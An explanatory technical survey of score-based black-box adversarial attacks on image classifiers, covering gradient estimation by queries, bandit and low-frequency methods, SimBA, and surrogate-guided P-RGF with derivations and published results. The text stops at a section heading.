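# Black-box attacks on image classifiers that combine queries with surrogate models and other priors

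## Attacking a classifier through its scores

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each possible class, such as a probability of 0.93 for "school bus" and small probabilities for the others. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, though a person still sees a school bus. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can compute such an alteration directly. But companies that sell image classification over the internet keep their weights private, so an outsider can only send in images and read the results. Researchers call this the black-box setting. The classifier under attack is the target model, an image sent to it together with its answer is a query, and an attack that uses the returned scores is a score-based attack.

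Queries take time and often cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai, a company whose filter for indecent images then cost at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. The methods of the day needed about a million queries for a hard case, which would have cost about $2,400 for a single image. Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of queries by giving the attacker some knowledge of the target before the first query.

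A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Inception-v3, the classifier that many of these papers attack, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, or 268,203 numbers. Its training data come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker may change the numbers only within a perturbation budget ε, and papers measure the change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so with a budget of 0.05 every number can change by up to 0.05. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. An ℓ2 budget of 16.4, a common choice at this image size, is enough to change every number by about 0.03, or to change about 268 of them from 0 to 1.

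An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier picks any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must pick the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

With the weights in hand, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes a loss f(x) from the scores, a number that grows as the classifier loses confidence in the correct class (minus the logarithm of that class's probability will do). The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the loss rises with each of the image's numbers. PGD starts at the original image and repeats the update

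xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η·gₜ)

where η is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. Under the ℓ2 norm gₜ is the gradient scaled to length 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm it is only the gradient's signs, +1 or −1 for each number. In both cases the gradient's length drops out and its direction is all that counts. Everything that follows depends on this, because an attacker who cannot see the gradient needs only a direction that resembles it.

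### Borrowing a gradient

An attacker can get such a direction from another model. They find or train a surrogate model, which is a classifier for the same task whose weights they hold. They then run PGD on it and send the finished image to the target. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such an attack can succeed without knowledge of the target's architecture, weights or training data. The search also uses no queries to the target.

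Adversarial examples made on one model often fail to fool another. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made adversarial examples on each of five ImageNet classifiers and tested them on the other four. Their untargeted examples fooled the other models between 61% and 95% of the time, but the changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows at most 12.75. With changes of 1 to 2, the rate was never above 16%. Targeted examples produced the chosen class on another model at most 4% of the time, even with the large changes. Attacking four models at once raised that rate to between 11% and 46% on the fifth, but required still larger changes.

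A pure transfer attack also has no way to recover if the surrogate's gradient leads to an image that the target classifies correctly, because the attacker gets no feedback from the target. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) attribute this weakness to the lack of an adjustment step.

### Measuring a gradient

An attacker can instead estimate the target's own gradient by changing the image slightly and observing how the scores change. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does this for one number in the image at a time. It raises the number slightly, lowers it slightly, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two values. Because the measurements come from the target, nothing is lost in transfer from a surrogate. But with two queries for each of 268,203 numbers, a full gradient takes 536,406 queries.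 At ten milliseconds a query, one step of PGD would take about an hour and a half. ZOO therefore updates small random batches of numbers and never computes the full gradient. For large images, it searches for a small noise pattern, initially 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to cover the picture.

Later attacks measure along random directions instead. Let u be a direction of length 1 in the space of images and σ a small distance. For a smooth loss,

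f(x + σu) ≈ f(x) + σ·(u·∇f(x))

where u·∇f(x) is the slope of the loss along u. Rearranged, this gives the finite-difference estimate

u·∇f(x) ≈ (f(x + σu) − f(x)) / σ

which costs one query, once the attacker has f(x). The slope is a single number. Multiplying it by u turns it back into a vector, the part of the gradient that lies along u. Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) does this for q random directions and takes the average:

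ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ uᵢ·(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)) / σ

If the directions are sampled uniformly, the expected value of the average points along the true gradient. It is 268,203 times shorter than the gradient, but this doesn't matter because PGD discards the length.

Ilyas and colleagues applied a closely related method, natural evolution strategies (NES), to this problem. NES draws each direction u from a Gaussian distribution and queries the classifier at both x + σu and x − σu. This doubles the queries per direction but cancels the error from the curvature of the loss. Against Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a random target class for each of 1,000 images, NES succeeded on 99.2% with a median of 11,550 queries. At Clarifai's rate, that would cost about $28 an image. The attack depends heavily on access to scores. In the variant where the attacker learns only the top label, the median rose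 to 2.7 million queries.

### What dimension does to the estimate

How good is an RGF estimate? The natural measure is its cosine similarity with the true gradient, 1 for the same direction and 0 for a perpendicular one, and recent work such as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) still uses it. Take any D mutually perpendicular directions in a D-dimensional space. The squares of their cosines with the gradient add up to 1, so a direction picked at random has a squared cosine of 1/D on average. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so q of them together capture roughly q/D. Cheng and colleagues prove a general formula for the error of such estimates, which for evenly drawn directions reduces to

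cosine² = q / (D + q − 1)

With 50 queries and D = 268,203, the cosine is about 0.014. For the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, D is 3,072 and 50 queries give a cosine of 0.13. The cosine grows only with the square root of the number of queries. At ImageNet size, a cosine of 0.1 takes about 2,700 random directions and a cosine of 0.5 takes about 89,000.

NES works even though the agreement between its direction and the gradient is only 0.014. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate a gradient estimate needs to be for an attack to succeed. They computed the true gradient for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept its sign at a random 20% of the positions and chose the other signs at random. After one step of size 0.05 along those signs, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong.

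Half of the randomly chosen signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. The effects of the right and wrong random signs cancel, leaving a fifth of the increase in loss that a perfect step would produce, provided the loss is roughly linear over that distance. This was enough for most images, because an ordinary classifier's loss rises so steeply along its gradient that an attack can succeed even when most of the step contributes nothing.

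The experiment does not fully justify using only 50 queries per step, because a cosine of 0.2 would take about 11,000 random directions. Attackers compensate by taking many steps. As long as the gradient changes little from one step to the next, the useful parts of the steps add up while the random errors partly cancel. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, RGF with 50 directions per step and an ℓ2 budget of 16.4 fooled Inception-v3 on 97.7% of images, using 1,309 queries on average, or about 26 steps.

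### Success rates and query counts

Results like these consist of a success rate and a query count. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the attacker gets misclassified within both the perturbation budget and a cap on queries. The query count is given as a mean or a median, and *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) treats a low count as the mark of a better attack. The two figures need to be read together because most papers average over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on the difficult images can appear to need few queries. In *Prior Convictions*, untargeted NES under the ℓ∞ norm has a mean of 1,735 queries with a cap of 10,000, but it failed on 22.2% of the images. If each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the mean would be about 3,570. A median is less sensitive to a few difficult images,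 but for the same reason it hides them.

Success rates also depend on the experimental set-up. Under the ℓ2 norm and the same query cap, NES succeeded against Inception-v3 on 65.6% of images in *Prior Convictions* and on 95.5% in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The attack and architecture were the same, so the gap of about 30 points must come from perturbation budgets, settings and choice of images.

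### Adversarial training

So far the target has been an ordinary classifier. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. A fast version makes each example with a single gradient step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), it cut a network's error rate on single-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that such figures can be misleading, because a network trained this way can learn to make its own gradient uninformative. This defeats an attacker who relies on that gradient but leaves the network vulnerable to examples made using another model.

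Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used several steps of PGD for each training example. They framed training as a minimum over a maximum, choosing the weights that minimise the average loss when every image carries the worst perturbation the budget allows. Multi-step training is slower, but for larger budgets it protected against PGD when their single-step training did not. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that single-step training works as well as multi-step training, with much less computation, if each step starts from a random point within the budget, although it can still collapse through what they call catastrophic overfitting.

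Mądry and colleagues reported discouraging results for attackers who rely on a surrogate. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on multi-step adversarial examples, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% when the attacker used the network's own gradient, to 64.2% on examples made with a separately trained robust copy, and only to 86.0% on examples made with an ordinarily trained copy.

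Even when adversarial examples made on a surrogate fail against the target, the surrogate's gradient may still point slightly in the right direction. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost perpendicular. But in 268,203 dimensions, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 to the target's would be as accurate as an estimate from about 2,700 random queries, and the attacker can compute it without querying the target. Information the attacker has before querying is called a prior. The smoothness of images and the gradient from the previous step can also serve as priors. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES is close to the best possible gradient estimate when the attacker has no prior, so any large saving in queries has to come from a prior. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that score-based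 attacks with a surrogate needed fewer queries than those without one.

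## A bandit attack using image structure and earlier gradients

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues first asked whether they could beat NES, the leading score-based attack at the time, by combining the same random measurements in a better way.

Each finite-difference measurement amounts to one linear equation about the unknown gradient g. After k measurements the attacker has

A·g = y

where each row of A is a direction and y lists the measured slopes. With 100 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many vectors fit the measurements. The least-squares method chooses the shortest of them. Its estimate and the NES estimate are

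ĝ_LSQ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

ĝ_NES = Aᵀy

The matrix AAᵀ contains the inner products of the directions. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, AAᵀ is the identity matrix and the two formulas agree. Random directions nearly meet these conditions, so the two estimates nearly agree.

Least squares is a useful benchmark because it is optimal in two senses. If the measurement errors are Gaussian and independent, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. When there are far fewer measurements than unknowns, no other estimator that fits the measurements exactly has a smaller error. So an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient can do little better than NES.

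Ilyas and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two estimates, but it is too loose to establish this at realistic sizes. For 300,000 dimensions and 100 queries, they calculate that the inner products of the two estimates with the gradient differ by at most 1.25‖g‖². The gap could not be that large anyway, because the least-squares value never exceeds ‖g‖² and the NES value is never negative. The error formula for RGF gives a better estimate of the gap. With 100 directions, the squared cosine is 100/268,302 for RGF and averages 100/268,203 for least squares, a difference of less than 0.04%.

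Compressive sensing could get past this limit. It recovers a vector from few measurements if the vector is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, in some known basis. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such a basis using the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images. They tried individual pixels, wavelets and principal components, but the gradients were not sparse in any of them, so they used two priors instead.

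### Earlier gradients and neighbouring pixels

The time-dependent prior comes from earlier steps of the attack. PGD moves the image a short distance at each step, so the gradient should not change much. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at each step. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They remained correlated even for ℓ2 steps of length 4, a typical perturbation budget for a whole attack.

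NES discards its gradient estimate after every step, so it makes no use of the similarity between successive gradients. The attacker never sees the true gradient, but they can keep the previous estimate and correct it, combining measurements from many steps. If the gradient did not change at all, fifty steps with 100 directions each would be as good as 5,000 directions at one point, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.14. Real gradients drift, so older measurements gradually become less useful.

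The data-dependent prior comes from the structure of images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and Ilyas and colleagues found that these pixels tend to have similar gradient values too. They divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles, replaced the values in each tile with their average, and compared the result with the original. The cosine similarity stayed fairly high even for large tiles.

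An attacker can therefore estimate one number per tile and colour channel. Using tiles 6 pixels wide, as the attack does, reduces the 268,203 unknowns to about 7,500. For the same number of random directions, the estimate's cosine with the tiled gradient is about six times the cosine a full-resolution search would achieve with the true gradient. The tiled estimate's own cosine with the true gradient is its cosine with the tiled gradient multiplied by the cosine between the tiled and true gradients. Tiling therefore helps as long as the cosine between those two gradients is above about one sixth.

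### The algorithm

In bandit optimisation, a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the reward for that action. In this attack, the action is a guess at the gradient, and the reward is the slope of the loss along that guess, which the attacker can measure with queries.

The attack keeps its guess from round to round as a latent vector v, an array with one number per tile and colour channel. It starts at zero. U(v) is v enlarged to the size of the image by copying each number across its tile. Under the ℓ2 norm, a round goes as follows.

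1. Draw a random Gaussian direction u of the same size as v, and form two variations on the current guess, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small number.
2. Enlarge both and query the target at x + σU(v + δu) and x + σU(v − δu). These are the round's only two queries for estimating the gradient.
3. Move the guess towards whichever variation gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference:

 Δ = u·[f(x + σU(v + δu)) − f(x + σU(v − δu))] / (δσ)

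 v ← v + λΔ

4. Enlarge the new guess and move the image a fixed distance η along it, staying within the budget:

 x ← Π(x + η·U(v)/‖U(v)‖)

The published pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would push the guess away from the gradient.

The ℓ∞ version keeps each entry of v between −1 and 1. The number p = (v + 1)/2 is therefore between 0 and 1, and works like the probability that the gradient is positive on that tile. The update multiplies p by e^(λΔ) and 1 − p by e^(−λΔ), then rescales both to sum to 1. The image moves by 0.01 along the signs of U(v).

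Although both queries include the current guess v, it has almost no effect on the difference between them. If the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance, v contributes equally to both values and cancels, leaving

Δ ≈ 2u·(U(u)·∇f(x))

Up to scale, this is the NES estimate from a single direction at tile resolution. The bandit attack adds these estimates together in v, whereas NES averages a batch of them, takes a step and starts again. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, therefore describe the two priors as essentially downsampling and momentum, the common optimisation technique of moving along a running sum of past gradients.

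Carrying the guess over also lets the attack move the image much more often. Under the ℓ∞ norm, NES uses 100 queries for each step, so 10,000 queries allow 100 steps. The bandit attack moves the image after every two queries, so the same number of queries allows 5,000 steps.

### Results on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. They chose the settings of each attack by grid search. The results against Inception-v3 were:

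| Norm | Attack | Mean queries over successes | Images failed | Mean queries on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, time prior only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, time prior only | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, both priors | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

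On the images that NES solved under the ℓ∞ norm, adding the time prior reduced the mean number of queries by 30%, from 1,735 to 1,214. The mean over all the images solved with the time prior was higher, at 1,781, because the prior also halved the failures and the newly solved images were harder. If the attack with the time prior solved every image that NES solved, the additional images took about 5,900 queries each on average.

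Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the mean query counts under ℓ∞ to about 3,570 for NES, 2,730 with the time prior and 1,530 with both priors, so each prior clearly helps. Ilyas and colleagues write that the full attack fails six times less often than NES under ℓ∞ and three times less often under ℓ2, but the ratios in their table are 4.8 and 2.2.

They then attacked two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, without retuning the settings. Under ℓ∞ the full attack again needed about half as many queries as NES. It also failed less often, at 3.4% against 10.4% for NES on ResNet-50 and 8.4% against 10.5% on VGG16. The ℓ2 results were less convincing. The failure rate on ResNet-50 was nearly the same as for NES, and on VGG16 it was higher, at 17.2% against 11.6%. Successful attacks on VGG16 still averaged 594 queries against 1,244 for NES, but on the images where NES had succeeded,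 the bandit attack averaged 1,219, a figure that probably includes failed attacks counted at the full 10,000 queries. The advantage over NES therefore depends partly on tuning the attack to its target.

### Searching low frequencies

Tiles are a crude way to make a perturbation smooth, because they have sharp edges. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, used the discrete cosine transform instead, the method behind JPEG compression. It writes each colour channel of a d-by-d image as a sum of d² wave patterns. Apart from a scale factor, the pattern with frequencies j₁ and j₂ has the value

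cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d]

at pixel (i₁, i₂). Small values of j₁ and j₂ give broad, smooth waves and large values give fine detail. To search low frequencies only, the attacker draws random amplitudes for the waves with both frequencies below rd, sets the other amplitudes to zero and converts the result back into an image. The fraction r controls how many dimensions remain. For a 224-by-224 image, r = 1/8 leaves 2,352 of 150,528.

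Guo, Frank and Weinberger added random noise of this kind to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often a ResNet-50 misclassified them. For noise of a given size, r = 1/8 caused the most misclassifications and unrestricted noise caused the fewest. To test how much an attacker loses by excluding the other frequencies, they also applied the restriction to a white-box attack, which uses the true gradient. With r = 1/8 the attack still succeeded on every image, although the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large. Success fell to 95.5% with r = 1/16 and to 56% with r = 1/32.

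They then restricted NES to low frequencies for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with r = 1/2, which keeps a quarter of the dimensions. The median number of queries over successful attacks fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. If the whole gradient lay in the remaining quarter of the dimensions, an equally accurate gradient estimate would take a quarter of the queries, but the median fell only by a factor of 1.8.

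An attacker who can compute gradients has less to gain from this restriction. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested it on gradient-based attacks and found that it helped against several defended models but weakened a white-box attack on NasNet, an undefended classifier. They concluded that low-frequency perturbations are not more effective in general and that they exploit weaknesses in the defences of the time. A black-box attacker still saves queries because the restriction leaves fewer directions to measure.

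A cosine basis also works without any gradient estimate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, in which the attacker picks a direction at random from a set of perpendicular directions and adds a small multiple of it to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the same amount, and if that fails too, moves on to another direction. An update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular and the attacker never reuses one, T accepted steps of length ε produce a perturbation of ℓ2 size exactly ε√T.

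Each direction can be one colour value of one pixel, or a low-frequency cosine wave. In one test on ResNet-50, 73% of the pixel directions lowered the probability when added or subtracted, compared with 98% of the cosine directions. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted SimBA averaged 1,665 queries with pixels and 1,283 with cosine waves, and succeeded on about 98% of images in both cases.

In the same comparison, the bandit attack with default settings averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5% of images. But Ilyas and colleagues had reported 993 queries and 90.3% success for it on ResNet-50 under the ℓ2 norm. Compared with those figures, SimBA fails less often but needs more queries, so whether SimBA uses fewer queries depends on how the bandit attack is run.

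The cosine basis also has drawbacks. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, it reduced SimBA's median from 7,038 queries to 4,854, but the attack still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel basis eventually succeeded on all of them. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the cosine basis needed slightly more queries than the pixel basis, 353 on average compared with 322.

Low-frequency search is still in use. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a score-based attack, draws its random directions from the lowest-frequency sixteenth of the cosine coefficients, which is 9,408 dimensions for a 224-by-224 image.

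### Regions that follow the picture

Tiles and cosine waves are the same for every image, but some newer attacks adapt their search regions to the image. Changing a whole region in one direction works well if the gradient has mostly the same sign across the region. If the signs differ, changes to some pixels raise the loss while changes to others lower it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, call this gain cancellation. Their attack, which uses only the top label, derives its starting direction from the image's frequency content without using any queries. It then tries to keep the coherent regions of that direction together as it refines them.

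*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses superpixels, which are compact groups of pixels with similar colours. Every colour value in the perturbation is either +ε or −ε, the limits of the ℓ∞ budget. In each iteration, the attack flips the signs in one colour channel of one superpixel and keeps the change if the loss does not fall. It starts with the whole image as one region, then divides it into at most 4 superpixels, then 16, then 64 and so on.

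Oe and colleagues tested the attack, which uses superpixels (regions fitted to the image), on 19 ImageNet models, most of them adversarially trained. They used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. After 1,000 iterations, the attack had a small advantage over four earlier attacks that used rectangular regions, with a success rate on average 2.10 percentage points higher than that of the best of them. The reported success rate includes images the model misclassified before the attack, so it overstates how often the attack changed the result. On an ordinary ResNet-50, one of the earlier attacks led after 100 iterations, with 50.1% against 47.5%, but the superpixel attack led after 1,000.

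*DP-TRAE* (2025) also groups neighbouring pixels into blocks, in a search modelled on SimBA. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) allows visible changes and searches an even smaller space by placing a few coloured rectangles on the image.

### The limit of a fixed basis

The cosine basis reflects a general fact about images, but a basis built from successful attacks might do better. Lord and colleagues tested this with a variant of SimBA called SimBA-PCA. They took a sample of images and computed the gradients of randomly chosen class scores, which serve as simple adversarial directions. They then applied singular value decomposition to a matrix of these gradients to extract an ordered set of perpendicular directions, starting with the one that best accounts for the sample. SimBA searched along the extracted directions when attacking other images.

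To test the adversarial basis, Lord and colleagues also ran SimBA with pixels, cosine waves and the principal components of the images. The adversarial basis clearly beat the pixels and the principal components, but a cosine basis with a well-chosen number of frequencies matched or slightly beat it. Both needed far more queries than an attack that used surrogate gradients directly as steps. Lord and colleagues conclude that SimBA probably can't do better with any single fixed basis than with a tuned cosine basis. A surrogate does better because it gives a new direction for each image and each step of the attack.

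A result in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap. A classifier's loss depends on the image only through the class scores, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of those scores. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so at any image the gradient lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. If the attacker knew that space, 50 random directions within it would give a cosine of about 0.22, compared with 0.014 in the full 268,203 dimensions. But the space depends on the target's weights and changes with the image, so a fixed set of 1,000 directions can't be expected to cover it for every image.

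Liu, Shi and colleagues approximate it with a reference model, which can have a different architecture and different training data from the target. They compute the reference model's gradients on a separate set of images, keep the parts that explanation methods mark as important, and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Existing attacks then draw their random directions from the compressed space. The researchers report that this restriction consistently improves the attacks. Their proof applies to one image at a time, and only experiments support the assumption that different models have similar spaces. In light of SimBA-PCA, a comparison with a tuned low-frequency search would be more informative.

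## Random search biased towards a surrogate's gradient (P-RGF)

A surrogate's gradient gives the attacker a new direction for each image and each step, but the attacker doesn't know how well that direction agrees with the target's gradient. Cheng and colleagues designed prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), an attack that measures this agreement with a few queries and uses the result to set how strongly to bias the random search towards the surrogate's gradient. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also starts from information learned in advance and adapts it using the target's outputs.

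Let v be the surrogate's gradient at the current image, scaled to length 1. Its agreement with the target's gradient is the cosine similarity

α = v·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

If α is negative the attacker reverses v, so only values from 0 to 1 matter. RGF draws its directions uniformly. P-RGF draws each one as

u = √λ·v + √(1−λ)·r

where r is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to v. To get r, the attacker draws a random vector, subtracts the part that lies along v and rescales the rest. The weight λ is the share of u's squared length that lies along v. Under uniform sampling that share averages 1/D, or about 0.000004 at ImageNet size, so even a λ of 0.01 is a strong bias. After drawing q directions, the attacker proceeds as in RGF.

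### The best weight

To choose λ, Cheng and colleagues define the loss of an estimate ĝ as

L(ĝ) = min E‖∇f(x) − bĝ‖²

where E is the average over the random directions and the minimum is over all scale factors b ≥ 0. The factor b is there because PGD discards the length of the estimate.

The length of the true gradient makes no difference either, so let it be 1. Expanding the square and choosing the best b gives L = 1 − F, where

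F = (E[ĝ·∇f])² / E‖ĝ‖²

The square root of F closely approximates the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient, so the best λ maximises F.

Both expectations are easy to work out. A single direction contributes (u·∇f)u to the estimate, and the inner product of this vector with the gradient is (u·∇f)². On average that is

m = λα² + (1−λ)(1−α²)/(D−1)

The first term comes from the surrogate. The second comes from r, which is spread evenly over the D − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v, where the gradient has the remaining 1 − α² of its squared length. The average contribution, taken as a vector, has squared length

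s = λ²α² + (1−λ)²(1−α²)/(D−1)²

and for q independent directions the result is

F(λ) = m² / [(1 − 1/q)s + m/q]

The term m/q is sampling noise, which shrinks as the attacker uses more directions. With λ = 1, every direction is v, so the q measurements are identical and F is α². A smaller λ adds information about the rest of the gradient but also adds noise.

F is a ratio of two quadratics in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives two candidates, one of which never falls between 0 and 1. The optimum λ* is therefore the other candidate or one end of the range:

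| Agreement with the target | λ* | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| α² ≤ 1/(D+2q−2) | 0 | Ignore the surrogate |
| In between | (1−α²)(α²(D+2q−2)−1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D+2q−2) − 1) | Mix |
| α² ≥ (2q−1)/(D+2q−2) | 1 | Use the surrogate's gradient alone |

The upper threshold, (2q−1)/(D+2q−2), is exactly the squared cosine of an RGF estimate from 2q − 1 random directions. The attacker should therefore rely on the surrogate alone once its gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about twice as many random directions as planned. The lower threshold is roughly the accuracy of a single random direction. Between the two, λ* rises with α and, provided the surrogate is better than a random direction, falls as q rises.

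### A worked example

For an Inception-v3 image, with D = 268,203 and 50 directions per step, the lower threshold is √(1/268,301), or about 0.0019, and the upper one is √(99/268,301), or about 0.0192. A surrogate whose gradient is only about one degree away from perpendicular to the target's is therefore good enough to use alone. With 500 directions per step, the upper threshold would rise to 0.061.

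Now suppose α = 0.0141. The surrogate alone then gives a similarity of 0.0141, almost the same as the 0.0137 from RGF alone. The formula gives λ* ≈ 0.021, and F(λ*) ≈ 0.000253, so mixing the two gives a similarity of about 0.0159, which is 13% higher than the surrogate alone.

That gain is modest for two nearly independent sources because of how P-RGF combines them. With λ = 0.021, each direction u has a cosine of 0.145 with v. The slope along u has a part due to v, about 0.145 × 0.0141 = 0.0020, and a part due to r, typically 0.0019 in size. The attacker multiplies their sum by u, so about half of the weight on each random direction r comes from the slope along v, which carries no information about r. Averaging over 50 directions reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

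Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, analyse an estimator that avoids the problem. The attacker measures the slope along v once, then measures the slopes along q random directions perpendicular to v and to each other, and adds up the results:

ĝ = (v·∇f)v + Σᵢ (uᵢ·∇f)uᵢ

No λ is needed, because the measured slope along v determines how much v counts. The sum is the projection of the gradient onto the space of the measured directions, and they prove that no other combination of those directions agrees better with the gradient. Its squared cosine is, on average,

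α² + q(1−α²)/(D−1)

This is never lower than plain RGF's, however bad the surrogate is, but the estimate takes one more query. P-RGF makes that query anyway, because it needs the slope along v to estimate α. The table compares the two estimators for 50 random directions.

| α (surrogate alone) | λ* | Similarity with P-RGF | Similarity with v measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.009 | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
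| 0.0100 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.0141 | 0.021 | 0.0159 | 0.0196 |
| 0.0180 | 0.076 | 0.0181 | 0.0226 |
| 0.0300 | 1 | 0.0300 | 0.0330 |

Cheng, Wu and Zhu also prove that, for smooth convex functions, the guaranteed error after a given number of steps is inversely proportional to the squared cosine. A classifier's loss is not convex, so the guarantee does not apply to attacks, but the similarity formula holds without convexity.

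The 2019 paper also proposes an alternative called gradient averaging. The attacker computes an ordinary RGF estimate, scales it to length 1 and takes a weighted average with v. The best weights are approximately proportional to the two similarities. In the example, the weights are nearly equal and the average reaches the same 0.0196.

### Accuracy and cost

The formula for λ* gives the most accurate direction the attacker can get from q biased samples, but it doesn't account for the queries those samples use. When λ* is 1, P-RGF skips the sampling and steps along v. This takes about three queries: one for f(x), one for the slope along v and, on average, one for estimating the length of the gradient. A mixed step takes another 50. At α = 0.0141, the surrogate alone provides 89% of the mixed estimate's similarity for about 6% of the queries, yet an attacker following the formula would still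 mix.

In Cheng and colleagues' version of gradient averaging, the attacker saves queries by using v alone whenever its weight in the average would be at least 1/(1+√2), or about 0.41. In the example, this happens when α is at least about 0.0097, half the threshold for P-RGF. At α ≈ 0.0097, the averaged direction would have been 1.7 times as accurate as v, so the attacker gives up considerable accuracy to save 50 queries.

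### Estimating the agreement

The attacker can't compute α directly because it depends on the target's gradient. The numerator v·∇f(x) is the slope along v, and one finite difference measures it. The denominator is the gradient's length, which the attacker can estimate from slopes along random directions. If w is uniformly random with length 1, the average of (w·∇f)² is ‖∇f‖²/D. Averaging S squared slopes therefore gives

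‖∇f‖ ≈ √[(D/S)·Σₛ (wₛ·∇f)²]

Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 and repeat the measurement only every ten steps, since the length changes slowly.

Ten queries are enough because the attacker needs to estimate only one number. In a space this large, the slopes along random directions follow a nearly Gaussian distribution whatever the gradient's direction, so the relative error depends on S and hardly on D. For S = 10, it is about 22%. Errors of this size do little harm. If the attacker estimated α as 0.018 when it was actually 0.0141, they would set λ to 0.076 instead of 0.021, and the similarity would fall from 0.0159 to 0.0152.

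The agreement also changes during an attack, so one estimate at the start isn't enough. Cheng and colleagues tracked it in attacks on Inception-v3, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The average α was highest at the start and declined over the steps, as did λ*. The P-RGF estimate remained more similar to the true gradient than the surrogate's gradient was.

They do not explain the decline, but a likely cause is that the first steps exploit most of what the two models have in common. After a few moves along v, the surrogate may already misclassify the image confidently, and its gradient then carries little information about the features that keep the target's answer correct. Selection may also contribute. Attacks tend to succeed early on images where the surrogate agrees well with the target, so if the averages cover only images still under attack, the later averages describe harder cases.

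### Adding image structure

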